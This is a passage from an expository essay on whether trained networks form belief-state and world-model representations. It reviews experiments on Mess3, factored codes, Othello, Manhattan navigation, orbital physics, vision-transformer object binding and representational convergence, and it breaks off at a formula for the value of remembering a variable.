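The translation theorem limits what information a good predictor can leave out, but only weakly constrains how it stores the rest. Finding out how trained networks store this information is easier when we know in advance which hidden variables they should track, and nobody can list those variables for an everyday scene such as a kitchen. Researchers therefore invent a random process with known hidden states and train a network on its output alone. They then calculate the belief state that an ideal observer would reach after each sequence and compare it with the network's activations.

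Most of these networks are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this list and adds its result to it. The list after the last layer determines the prediction of the next token.

### A fractal inside a small transformer

Suppose a strawberry sits in one of three bowls, A, B or C. Each second it stays put with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other bowls with probability 0.15. An unreliable camera then reports the right bowl with probability 0.6 and each wrong one with probability 0.2. The sequence of reports is an example of a process called *Mess3*.

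An observer who starts with even odds and sees an A gives bowl A a probability of 0.6. A second A raises this to about 0.73. If the second report is B instead, the probabilities become about 0.32 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.17 for C. We can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one bowl. Each report maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, so after many reports the possible belief states form a fractal of copies within copies.

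In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on Mess3. Its residual stream had 64 numbers per token. They fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the three probabilities, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal.

A linear map from 64 numbers might produce a pattern by chance, so the experiment included several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the map was fitted on 20% of the data and applied to the other 80%. When the same belief states were assigned to the wrong inputs, the best map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

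For Mess3, the belief state and the forecast of the next letter determine each other, so a network that represented only its forecasts could show the same fractal. The team's second test avoided this problem by using the process described earlier, in which two of every three symbols are coin tosses and the third is 1 if exactly one of those tosses is 1. After the first toss, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor must remember the first to forecast the third symbol.

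This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely followed the distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, so 1 is perfect.) For distances between next-symbol forecasts, R² was only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers, so a probe of one layer would have missed part of it.

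Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts the same process perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly, so perfect prediction doesn't require the linear format that training produced. The 2024 experiments used processes with only three to five hidden states and didn't test whether the networks use their belief states.

### One code for the whole or one for each part

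Now suppose there are five strawberries, and each moves among its own three bowls. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible arrangements. A *joint* code stores a probability for each arrangement, which takes 242 numbers because the probabilities add up to 1. A *factored* code stores two numbers for each strawberry, ten in all.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, worked out when the ten numbers are enough. Take two parts, or *factors*, of a process, with separate beliefs b₁ and b₂. Suppose the probability of writing token x while the first part moves from r to r′ and the second from s to s′ is a product, $T_1^{(x)}(r\to r')\,T_2^{(x)}(s\to s')$. The parts are then *conditionally independent*. Once the observer sees x, its new belief in the pair (r′, s′) is proportional to

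$$\sum_{r,s} b_1(r)\,b_2(s)\,T_1^{(x)}(r\to r')\,T_2^{(x)}(s\to s') = \Big[\sum_r b_1(r)\,T_1^{(x)}(r\to r')\Big]\Big[\sum_s b_2(s)\,T_2^{(x)}(s\to s')\Big]$$

The right side is again a product. If the observer starts with independent beliefs about the parts, it can keep updating each one separately without losing information. This holds even if the parts influence each other, as long as the tokens reveal the influence. For instance, the second strawberry could move faster whenever the camera reports the first in bowl A.

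A joint code takes 242 dimensions, even though ten numbers fix all its entries, because the beliefs those numbers describe form a curved surface that extends through all 242. With two parts of two states each, for example, the possible joint beliefs fill a tetrahedron. Those that are products of separate beliefs about each part form a two-dimensional surface that bends through all three of the tetrahedron's dimensions. A factored code flattens this surface into a square, with one axis for each part.

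To see which code a transformer would learn, Shai and colleagues ran five independent processes side by side, three of them Mess3 processes and two *Bloch Walks*. A Bloch Walk has no finite set of ordinary hidden states, but two numbers summarise everything in its past that matters for predicting its future. At each step, each Mess3 process produced one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk one of four, and the researchers merged the five symbols into a single token. This gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the total to 433 tokens. Under one natural numbering, token 347 stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, but the network receives only an arbitrary label.

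After training, a linear map recovered the belief states of all five factors. That would be possible with either a factored or a joint code, so the researchers counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. Before training, the count was about 100. Early in training it fell below what a factored code needs, then rose and settled at 11. A joint code would need about 135; its remaining dimensions vary very little.

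These networks had 120 numbers per token, too few for the full joint code, so they alone can't show whether a network would learn the factored code when both codes fit. But transformers with 480 numbers per token, ample room for the joint code, also learned the factored code. The main runs used eight-token sequences, and runs with 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

Another experiment linked the five processes in a chain, so that the symbol from one process selected the rules for the next. The factors were then only conditionally independent. The activations again shrank to about ten dimensions.

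### Does each factor have its own subspace?

A network that uses few dimensions could still mix the factors instead of representing each one separately, as in the earlier example of position and ripeness.

To look for separate subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied each of the five factors' symbols in turn while holding the other four factors' symbols fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations moved. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, and the pooled set spanned 12, so the factors share few directions. This comparison alone doesn't show that the subspaces are at right angles, because two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. A direct measure of overlap, which is more convincing, fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of factors, though only for each factor's two main directions, the number needed to represent its belief state. Those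 two directions also contained most of the predicted pattern.

The separation begins before the first layer, in the *embedding*, the fixed list of numbers that a transformer substitutes for each token. After training, the embeddings varied in about 12 directions. Separate codes for the five symbols would take exactly 12, two for each of the three Mess3 processes and three for each of the two Bloch Walks. The network had therefore learned from the statistics alone which tokens share a hidden symbol.

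The experiment is strong evidence about how networks arrange predictive information. Unlike the test with coin tosses, it can't show that they store anything beyond the forecast of the next symbol, because in these processes each factor's belief state matches the forecast of its next symbol one to one.

### When a factored code loses accuracy

Suppose a camera reports the positions of two strawberries, each equally likely to be in bowl A or bowl B. Four times in five the report is correct, and otherwise it is a random pair of letters. The camera reports both strawberries in A. The correct belief differs from the best belief that treats the strawberries as independent:

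| Where the strawberries are | Correct belief | Best factored belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both in A | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Only the first in A | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Only the second in A | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both in B | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the first strawberry turns out to be in B, the whole report was probably noise, so the second is much less likely to be in A. A factored code can't record this link, so it loses about 0.09 bits here.

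Shai and colleagues created the same conflict by replacing a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones. They trained transformers with eight values of ε between 0 and 0.5. In every case the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when ε was at most 0.05, but with more noise they slowly expanded into further dimensions, which improved the forecasts. Even at ε = 0.5, the final spread of variation looked more like the factored code than the joint one.

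The team concludes that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring. The runs show that networks learn the factored code first even when it makes their predictions less accurate, but this could reflect a bias towards representing the parts separately or a bias towards using few dimensions. A factored code captures most of the predictable structure with ten numbers, and training might find any such low-dimensional approximation first, whether or not it matched the parts of the process. A process whose best low-dimensional code mixes its parts would be a better test.

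Recurrent networks, which update one internal state as they read, showed the same tendency, but less sharply than transformers. In a simple recurrent network with 32 internal numbers, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, compared with about 16 in one with 64 numbers. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, spread their activations more widely even with 32 numbers. A linear readout could recover every factor from all of these networks, and none came close to the joint code, including a recurrent network with 256 numbers.

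### Two agents that respond to each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that respond to each other, as a cook and a helper do in a kitchen. Each agent is a small random machine with a hidden memory, and its output becomes the other agent's input. An observer who sees both outputs therefore sees everything that passes between the agents. Each memory's next state depends only on its previous state and these visible signals, so the observer's beliefs about the two memories stay independent if they start independent. In one experiment, the first agent had three memory states. The second had two memory states and two possible pending actions, which makes four combinations. A joint code for the beliefs takes 3 × 4 − 1 = 11 numbers, while a factored code takes 2 + 3 = 5.

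A linear readout of a trained transformer recovered both agents' belief states with an R² of at least 0.992. But when the researchers swapped the agents' roles, the readout already reached at least 0.83 before training. The sequences had only eight tokens, each with six possible values, and a linear map can recover a lot from untrained activations on so small a problem.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. The researchers replaced one agent's belief state in the network's activations with that agent's belief state from a different sequence. They then compared the network's forecast with what an ideal observer would predict if only its belief about that agent had changed. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original forecast and this target. Blending the old and new belief states shifted the forecasts by intermediate amounts, as expected.

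These edits required fitting a map from belief states to activations. Reversing the probe was less reliable because probes sometimes picked up faint directions that tracked the belief state but had little effect on the output. A probe can therefore read a variable that the network uses and still give the wrong direction for editing it.

The edits worked in most of the set-ups but failed in two loops that included a third type of process. In the worst case, the edit closed −41% of the gap, so the edited forecast was further from the target than the original forecast was. Nobody has explained this failure. The edits took place just before the output, so the successes show that the network computes its forecast from the belief states, but not that earlier layers use those states to compute the next ones.

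The factored code's size advantage over the joint code grows with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone", where each agent passes its output to the next, the factored code takes $8N$ numbers for $N$ agents, while the joint code takes $9^N - 1$. For three to five agents, the number of dimensions the transformers used differed by at most one from the number predicted for a factored code.

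Ehrlich and colleagues also tested what happens when the observer sees less. In another pair of agents, an ideal observer of both outputs needs about 8 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its beliefs. If one agent's outputs are missing, it needs about 22, because it can no longer tell what each memory received and its beliefs about the two become entangled. Transformers trained on the full record used 16 dimensions on average, and those trained on one agent's outputs used about 27. The count was higher with partial observation in all ten comparisons, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variation. Partial observation can therefore make a model's representation more complex. For example, a camera that shows the strawberry but not the cook's hands could make it harder for a model to represent the two separately.

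### Looking for belief states in language models

All these networks were small and were trained only on the artificial process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six existing open language models without modifying them. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, so the model had to infer both the rules and the hidden state from the prompt. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

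In the later part of the prompt, a linear readout recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. These figures overstate the match, because for most types of process, much of the belief state was still readable when the prompt came from a simplified process in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. Comparing the full and simplified processes is more informative. The readout worked better for the full process in most cases, and the gap tended to be larger where the theory predicts it should be. For two of the four types of process, more of the belief state could also be read from the activations than from the correct next-letter probabilities.

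Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state in the activations for the last ten letters. Edits in the final third of the layers moved the forecasts close to what the new belief state implied, while inserting a random belief state didn't bring them closer to that. It is unclear whether the models use the part of the belief state that doesn't affect the very next letter. The processes were selected for low randomness and distinctive patterns, and the results were weaker in the smallest model.

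*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used training data closer to ordinary language than letters from a random process. A language model wrote about 100 million tokens while a hidden variable with eight states nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The variable usually kept its state and occasionally moved to a neighbouring state on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text where the variable could jump between any two states reached 0.41 on the same documents, so only the 0.08 difference reflects knowledge of the ring.

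The arrangement of the states gives clearer evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first move so that traces of earlier states couldn't create a ring. The true order fitted the averages best of the 2,520 ways to order eight states on a ring. In the control networks, it fitted no better than most. The ring explained 38% of the variation between the averages.

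Nobody knows the hidden variables behind ordinary text, so the results of a search for them can't be checked directly. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of the three random groupings used as controls. One of the five seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Pushing the activations towards one of its corners changed the generated text in the expected direction with a score of 0.42, but a random grouping scored 0.36. Levinson reasonably calls the evidence preliminary.

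### Why a factor need not be an object

The factors in these experiments have no location, size or edge. Their number is fixed, and each contributes a symbol to every token. A strawberry, by contrast, can leave the picture, disappear behind a box or be eaten, and a network has to infer which pixels belong to it.

Objects that look identical may also not be conditionally independent, even if they move without affecting each other. Suppose two identical strawberries move among three bowls, and a perfect camera shows one in bowl A and one in bowl B. Given the picture, each strawberry is equally likely to be in either bowl. If their positions were independent, the probability that both are in A would be 1/4, but the picture rules this out.

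A model that predicts pictures doesn't need to distinguish individual strawberries, so its variables could describe the contents of each bowl instead. Those variables wouldn't be independent either, because a strawberry that leaves bowl A must end up in B or C. Neither set of variables gives an exact factored code, and we can't tell from the experiments with noisy tokens which approximation a network would learn.

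Even an exact factored code may not be unique. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two output streams can be described as two agents responding to each other, even if two agents did not produce it. The description saves dimensions only if the agents' memories are small, and several ways of dividing the process may save equally many. It is an open question which of these a transformer would learn.

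## What do networks trained on games, physics and images represent?

In a board game, people agree on what the parts are. Each square holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing, and anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from a list of moves. If a network is given only the moves, researchers can check whether its activations track variables that people already use, such as what each square holds.

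### Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello, where players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move given as one of 60 arbitrary tokens and no description of the rules or the shape of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another network, whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so the results can't come simply from memorising games.

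The team then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than on a network with random weights. A small neural network used as a probe had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. When the team adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a flipped disc, the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

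*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The probes were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, but the network records, for each square, whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its rule every turn. A linear probe for "mine" or "yours" works well, and adding the corresponding direction to the activations changes the predicted moves as expected.

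Later experiments tested whether networks represent the Othello board across different models and rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on more than one set of rules. A probe fitted on the classic game could be used to edit the model's representation of the board in a variant about as well as the variant's own probe, so the two games shared much of their board representation.

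A network can represent the board without using it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer Othello network, but editing this representation controlled the moves in a four-layer network and not in the one-layer network. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested a chess network on move sequences designed to provoke illegal predictions. The board that a probe read from the activations was more accurate than the network's moves, and training the network to report the board as well as predict moves hardly reduced its errors. These chess results suggest that the board in the activations is only weakly linked to the choice of move.

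In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the results of four well-known probing studies, including the Othello work, with what can be predicted from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. The successful edits are therefore better evidence for a board representation than the probe scores are.

### Maps of Manhattan

Making legal moves is also weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random will pick a legal one on more than 99% of boards. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for tests that look beyond the next move.

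Their tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which two sequences of moves lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. These states are the counterpart of causal states for rules without probabilities. The *compression* test takes two sequences that reach the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after each. The *distinction* test takes sequences that reach different states and measures how many of the continuations that are legal after only one of them the network handles correctly.

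The team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each trip was written as its origin and destination, followed by compass directions. One network was trained only on shortest routes, and it found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Another was trained on random walks. The team also applied the tests to two of the original Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random ones.

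| Training data | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips or games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | almost 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

In the last column, a random legal move replaced the network's own choice 10% of the time. The networks trained on random behaviour did far better, both on the maps and in Othello. They also had much more data. The championship network learned from about 112,000 games and the random one from 20 million. But a third taxi network, with 17 times as many parameters as the first, learned from 31 million nearly shortest routes, over ten times as many as the first, and scored only 0.05 on compression and 0.24 on distinction. So variety in the data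 probably matters more than quantity here.

Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so training a network to predict them does little to teach it how to continue after one. Like a network trained on recordings of a single agent, it can model the drivers without modelling the streets. Its failure on detours is a serious fault in a navigation system, but only weak evidence that it poorly predicts the trips it was trained on.

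The failures of the network trained on random walks are harder to explain away. A linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 99% of the time, yet the network failed half the compression tests. The test is strict, since one disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. Still, the network's predictions must have depended on the route taken to an intersection as well as the intersection itself. The map the team drew from the network's routes included streets with impossible directions. The true map with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

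### What the next move leaves out

The training target helps explain which distinctions a network drops. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained networks that had learned to predict Othello moves, this time to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards. The networks often recovered only enough of the board to choose a legal move.

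A perfect predictor must distinguish between boards that allow the same moves now but different ones later. However, training a network on one move at a time more directly reinforces the distinctions that affect the immediate move.

This result is consistent with the probes' high accuracy. If a probe is wrong on 1.7% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about a third of the time. A network can therefore contain good variables for nearly every square without having a reliable variable for the board as a whole.

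Like the artificial processes, Othello has a fixed set of variables, so a network can learn to represent all 64 squares without having to learn which parts of its input belong together.

### Kepler's variables or Newton's?

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them. Both descriptions predict an orbit, so orbits are a good test of which variables a predictor uses.

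Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small sample of the true forces, but it predicted the rest badly. They fitted formulas to the force strengths it predicted for five sets of solar systems and got five different laws. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which depends on a mass, m₁, but not on distance. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

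Two replies from 2026 attribute the failure to different causes. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the format of the data and the length of the network's memory. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. A network with such a distorted map of space can't easily compute the distances it would need to calculate the force.

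Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. The best linear probes gave these results:

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network encoded Kepler's variables most accurately when it saw many past positions, and Newton's when it saw only two. Its forecasts were also better with many positions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. The better forecasts therefore came with Kepler's variables, which physicists consider less fundamental than Newton's.

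This is good evidence that architecture can determine which of two sets of meaningful variables a network represents, though it relies on probes alone. The networks also differed only in degree, since an R² of 0.9 means that each contained a good deal of information about the other description. In these simulations, the sun's pull on the planet was a fixed function of the planet's position, so a network could compute this force without learning how force depends on mass.

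Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the original result to the test instead. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input. After further training on forces, the correlation fell to 0.05. This training used a single value for the star's mass and weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance.

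I'm persuaded that the further training damaged something useful. But the probe's estimates were still off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them contained an inverse-square term plus an unexplained remainder. The network seems to have contained a usable approximation to the force, which is more than the original test suggested, but not Newton's law.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a much more exact match. Researchers trained a network on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels, then compared the frequencies in its internal variables with the sizes of the orbits. By Kepler's third law, frequency is proportional to size raised to the power −1.5, and the fitted power was −1.4991. However, any variable that repeats once per orbit will obey this law, because the orbits do. The result shows that the network isolated the orbital frequency, but not that it represents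 what causes that frequency.

### Building the physics in

Designers can also build some of the structure into a model. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) trained models on three bodies that attract one another, then tested them with gravity reversed so that the bodies repel. Models with built-in energy conservation stayed stable over long forecasts, and models that kept the strength of gravity as a separate factor responded correctly to the reversal. Only a model with both features did both. Training on ordinary gravity doesn't test whether a model has this separate factor, because the bodies attract in every forecast it is scored on.

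A variable can also be available to a model without guiding its forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that used two frames of a simulated pendulum to forecast its next 20 seconds of motion. Both had learned from labels to output the pendulum's angle and velocity. The first predicted its own image features and converted them into an angle at each step. The second converted the images into an angle and velocity once, then used learned mechanics to update those values. The typical error was 0.88 radians for the first network and 0.22 for the second.

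In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether a network uses such variables. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe read the pendulum's energy almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from a different swing, and the forecast changed no more than it did after a random edit.

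The network could predict the next state without the energy, because its input already included the angle and velocity, which determine that state. When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, editing the energy changed the prediction as expected. This is unsurprising, since the height depends directly on the energy. A copy of the energy could also remain elsewhere in the activations after an edit to one direction. Still, the same result held for energy or angular momentum in several other systems, including waves and an electrical circuit.

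Similarly, a network that receives data on every particle in the kitchen could encode the strawberry's position in a readable form without ever using it.

### Which patches belong together?

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. If a strawberry covers six patches, the network has six lists and no single list reserved for the fruit. To represent the strawberry as one thing, the network has to *bind* the patches, marking them as parts of the same object.

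*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that a probe can predict from a network's activations whether two image patches belong to the same object. The signal appeared in several large networks that nobody had trained to separate objects, and was especially clear in DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images. Comparisons between networks suggested that the signal comes from training rather than from the networks' design. The study didn't establish that the networks' performance depends on the signal.

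Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that this signal is largely local. The further apart two patches of an object are, the less likely the probe is to group them, until the probability levels off above zero. The signal is therefore weaker for large objects. It also separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than two of different kinds, and it groups parts with their wholes. The pattern held for two sets of photographs, two families of networks and three types of probe.

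So the networks have something between a texture detector and an object variable. If a picture has two strawberries side by side, a person would count two, but the signal might show that every patch is strawberry without reliably showing where one fruit ends and the other begins.

Some networks are designed to make this separation explicit. In *Slot Attention*, a fixed number of slots compete for the parts of an image, and each slot summarises the parts assigned to it. If training goes well, each strawberry gets its own slot and therefore its own variable. But the designers built in the assumption that a scene consists of a few separate things, and a slot can still represent half a strawberry or a patch of table. The 2025 binding study suggests that strengthening the signal in ordinary vision transformers might make explicit slots unnecessary.

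Singal also found that partly covering an object doesn't weaken binding once the object's size is taken into account. But those objects were in still photographs and remained partly visible. When a strawberry rolls behind a cereal box, no strawberry patches are left to bind. A video predictor would have to store the strawberry's position, and as with the strawberry in the drawer, losing that information would barely raise its average error. Predicting most frames accurately is therefore poor evidence that a network tracks hidden objects.

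### Do different networks converge?

If object variables are a good way to model the world, networks trained on different kinds of data might learn the same ones. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) describes as the claim that networks with different data, designs and objectives converge on a common statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things, and the hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

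The usual test compares which items two networks represent as similar. Researchers might start with 1,000 captioned photographs. For a photograph of a strawberry, they list the ten photographs with the closest activations in a vision network and the ten captions closest to the strawberry's caption in a language model. If three of those captions belong to the listed photographs, the strawberry photograph scores 0.3. Chance would give about 0.01. The average over all the photographs is the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score.

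In early results, the representations of more capable language models matched those of vision models better. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also found common structure when several captions could fit an image and several images could fit a caption. But *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) objects that the original comparisons used small, sparse datasets. If a dataset contains only one strawberry, the strawberry's nearest neighbours may just be other food, and two networks can agree on that without sharing finer distinctions. The paper also found that the trend levels off for recent language models and that richer captions don't close the gap.

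*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. But a vision model and a language model are still much less alike than two vision models or two language models.

That gap may not close with scale. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) found that no linear map could align existing vision and language representations, and argues that the mismatch comes from the data. This is plausible because a caption such as "a strawberry on a plate" doesn't give the strawberry's exact position or the pattern of its seeds, and no amount of training on captions can restore what they omit.

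*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks must agree up to a rotation under stricter conditions. The two kinds of data must depict the same world, and the training pairs within each kind must relate the same states of that world. The training method belongs to the same family as the one Klindt and colleagues analysed, which rewards a network for giving related observations similar codes. A 109-million-parameter text network trained this way matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did, so the choice of training target can matter much more than scale.

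Even a high similarity score wouldn't show that two networks share a variable for strawberries. The score compares distances between whole activations, and a rotation that mixes the variables leaves those distances unchanged. The score could also be high because both networks represent kitchen scenes with similar lighting as similar.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if it splits information about one thing into disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. The proposal, which grew out of research on evolving neural networks, distinguishes a representation that is adequate for a task from one that is well organised.

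The Manhattan networks fit this description because they treated the same intersection differently depending on the route. The networks trained on random Othello games and on independent artificial processes fit it much less well, so fracture isn't inevitable. If fracture is common in networks trained on ordinary images, a network might have one variable for strawberries on plates and another for strawberries in bowls. It could predict both scenes accurately, but someone who found and edited the first variable would not change the second.

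## Are the variables a predictor finds the ones people care about?

A standing sound wave at about 34 hertz can form between the end walls of a kitchen five metres long. The air pressure rises at one end while it falls at the other, then the reverse happens. Two numbers, the strength of the wave and its point in the cycle, describe its effect on the pressure everywhere in the room. Their later values can be predicted well from their current ones, and a microphone almost anywhere in the room can measure them. Together they make an excellent variable by the standards of closure and redundancy, but hardly anyone except an acoustic engineer has a reason to think about it.

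Suppose an original painting hangs beside a perfect copy. Both reflect light in the same way, so a camera's next frame doesn't depend on which one is the original. The paintings differ only in their histories, but people may pay millions more for the original. A model that also predicts the owner's behaviour needs a variable for which painting the owner *believes* is the original. If a thief swaps the two unnoticed, that belief still predicts what the owner will say, and the true history adds almost nothing to the prediction. A model can therefore predict people well without representing something they care about.

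For strawberries, cups and chairs, what is useful for prediction seems to overlap with what matters to people. Whether we should expect the same overlap in other minds depends on what causes it.

### Four possible causes

People and cameras pick up similar signals. *Back into Plato's Cave* cites the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every organism has its own perceptual world, which consists of heat gradients for a tick and echoes for a bat. A predictor that received only air-pressure readings would benefit from modelling the standing wave, but would detect the strawberry only if it disturbed the air. If a predictor's sensors differed from ours, colour would probably be the first variable we no longer shared with it. We would be more likely to still share shape and position, because they affect light, touch and echoes.

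Language models offer a partial test of this question because they learn about the world from text rather than through senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on about 4,442 words. According to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the models matched people most closely on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on features of bodily movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, came closer to people than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM, though these models differ in other ways too.

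People also act at a particular scale. They can pick up a strawberry but not one of its molecules. A robot the size of a bacterium could learn the strawberry's position from the same video of the kitchen, but it could never move the fruit, so it would have less reason than a person to prefer that variable to a map of the moisture on the strawberry's skin.

People choose what goes into most training data. Photographers put the strawberry in the middle of the picture, and writers mention it but not the standing wave. By contrast, a camera at a random point on the Earth's surface would usually film the sea. A model trained on such recordings could still find objects, but it would give them capacity according to how much of the footage they explained, which has little to do with how much people value them.

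Finally, two people can communicate with the word "strawberry" only if they apply it to nearly the same things. For 1,000 objects, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which ones a new word covers. A child who considered all of these equally plausible would need to be told whether the word applied to each object. Children learn words from a few examples, so they must already favour roughly the groupings that other speakers use. Language thus depends on people favouring similar groupings, and a model trained on text learns those groupings from it. A model without language might still separate strawberries from lemons, but nothing would move its boundary between red and orange towards the conventional one. It would also have almost no way to learn which painting was the original.

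*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) compared language with vision as sources of meaning. A model that learned only from the words in the recordings was generally better at matching people's judgments of which nouns are related than models that linked words to what was in view. But the visual models' predictions still correlated with people's judgments after the researchers controlled for the language model's predictions, so vision contributed something that the words alone did not.

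### How goals select variables

Suppose a kitchen robot can remember only one bit, either whether the curtain is bright or whether the strawberry fell on the floor. The curtain's brightness helps predict thousands of pixels, while the fall left no visible mark. The robot must serve the strawberry or throw it away. Serving a clean strawberry earns 1 point, serving a fallen one loses 10, and throwing either away scores 0. One strawberry in ten falls.

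The value of remembering a variable V is the improvement it allows in the best available decision:

$$\text{value}(V)=E_V\Big[\max_a E[U\mid a,V]\Big]-\max_a E[U\mid a]$$

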